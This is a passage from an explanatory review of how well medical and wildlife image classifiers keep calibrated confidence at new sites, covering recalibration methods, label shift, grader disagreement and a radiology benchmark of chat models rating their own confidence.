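A new source doesn't always cause overconfidence. *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* tested six pretrained networks on an external set of photographs. Five had an ECE between 0.022 and 0.040, about the same as on the development images. The ECE of the sixth, a masked autoencoder, rose to 0.101. This network averaged 82% accuracy across the classes, but its probabilities were less informative than always reporting each class's share of the images. Temperature scaling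 hardly changed the external results, but fitting a separate scale for each class on the development images lowered the error for all six networks.

*DeepForestVisionV2* (2026), a model for identifying animals in African forests, had an ECE of 0.17 on deployment videos because it was underconfident. A warden who set an alarm to sound only above 80% confidence would miss many correct detections of crop-raiding animals.

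Other camera-trap models lose so much accuracy that they are almost certainly overconfident unless their confidence also falls sharply. In *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, O’Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026) cite a network trained on over 3 million images from 18 studies in the United States, whose accuracy fell from about 97% to as low as 36% on other datasets from the same region. They don't discuss the network's confidence, but if it had still averaged 97% on the dataset with 36% accuracy, the ECE there would have been at least 0.61.

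Disagreement within an ensemble can sometimes flag images from a new source even when the ensemble's confidence is badly calibrated there. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) describes an ensemble that refers an image to a radiologist when its members disagree too much. The developers had set the limit on disagreement so that half the images would fall within it. On an external set of 614 images, the ECE was 0.19 and only 126 images (20.5%) fell within the limit. Further checks left 83.7% of the images for a radiologist to review. The rule caught much of the uncertainty at the new source but removed most of the labour saving that would justify installing the system.

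### Choosing a method before seeing the new site

Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026), in *MVC-Bench*, tested whether a hospital could compare recalibration methods on its own images and trust the best one to work elsewhere. They used image-and-text models adapted to retinal photographs, tissue slides and chest X-rays. They ranked seven options by ECE on familiar data and again on data from other sources, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau.

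The average tau over 30 comparisons was −0.06, about what unrelated rankings would give, and 17 of the 30 were negative. None was significantly positive, but that alone would mean little, because in a ranking of seven only a few of the 21 pairs can switch order before significance is lost. Ferianc and colleagues' comparisons on artificially damaged images did show some agreement on average. For these medical models, the ranking on familiar data was close to useless for choosing a method.

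### Several changes at once

It is usually hard to say why calibration fails at a new site. In Poyrazer and colleagues' study, the country, camera and patients all changed, and the share of eyes needing referral fell from 40.6% in India to 26.2% in France. Even if only that share had changed (a pure label shift), an eye with a correct referral probability of 0.80 in India would have one of about 0.68 in France, while a correct probability of 0.80 for "no referral" would rise to about 0.89. A single temperature can't lower one and raise the other.

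Correcting only for label shift can also fail. Sharma and Tapadiva tried a standard label-shift correction on the blood cell images, with three new sources and six mixtures of cell types. It made classification worse on average in all 18 combinations, because the scanner had changed as well.

The labels may also change. Suppose a classifier grades 100 borderline eye images "moderate" with a confidence of 0.8. If graders at one hospital would give 80 of them the same grade and graders at another would give it to only 50, the classifier is calibrated at the first hospital and overconfident by 0.3 at the second, even though the images are identical.

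*CalibCause* (2026) gives some evidence that this happens with diabetic eye disease. A model trained without EyePACS, a large American collection, scored 0.524 on it, where 1 is perfect agreement with the graders and 0 is chance agreement. Moving the four cut-off points between grades, using 200 labelled EyePACS images, raised the score to 0.597. The same step added only 0.011 for a model already trained on EyePACS. *CalibCause* attributes the difference to graders placing the boundaries in different places. This is plausible, but moving the cut-offs would also help if a different camera made the model rate every eye as slightly healthier or sicker, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the two causes.

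Another weakness is the small number of sites. In Roschewitz and colleagues' study, the tissue task's 119,958 images from new hospitals came from only two hospitals, and the chest X-ray task had one new source. More images from the same hospital make the calibration estimate for that hospital more precise, but they help little in estimating calibration at other hospitals. Images from the same site may also be less independent than they seem. Poyrazer and colleagues' French set contained both eyes of each patient, and the two eyes usually had the same grade. They estimated that the 1,744 images were worth about 950 independent ones.

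### Chat models that state their own confidence

Multimodal chat models can read a medical image and state their confidence directly, instead of supplying a softmax probability. RadLE 2.0, from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, tested 16 models on 200 radiology cases and asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 4. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a confident correct diagnosis earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model but had a lower score. Newer versions of both models have since come out. Several models would have scored much higher if they had declined more cases. The score doesn't measure calibration. If gains and losses match at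 every level of confidence, a model does best by claiming full confidence whenever it is more than 50% sure and declining otherwise, so it gains nothing by reporting 60% confidence as 60%. RadLE 2.0 also doesn't test shift, because it doesn't compare a model's confidence on cases from familiar and new sources.
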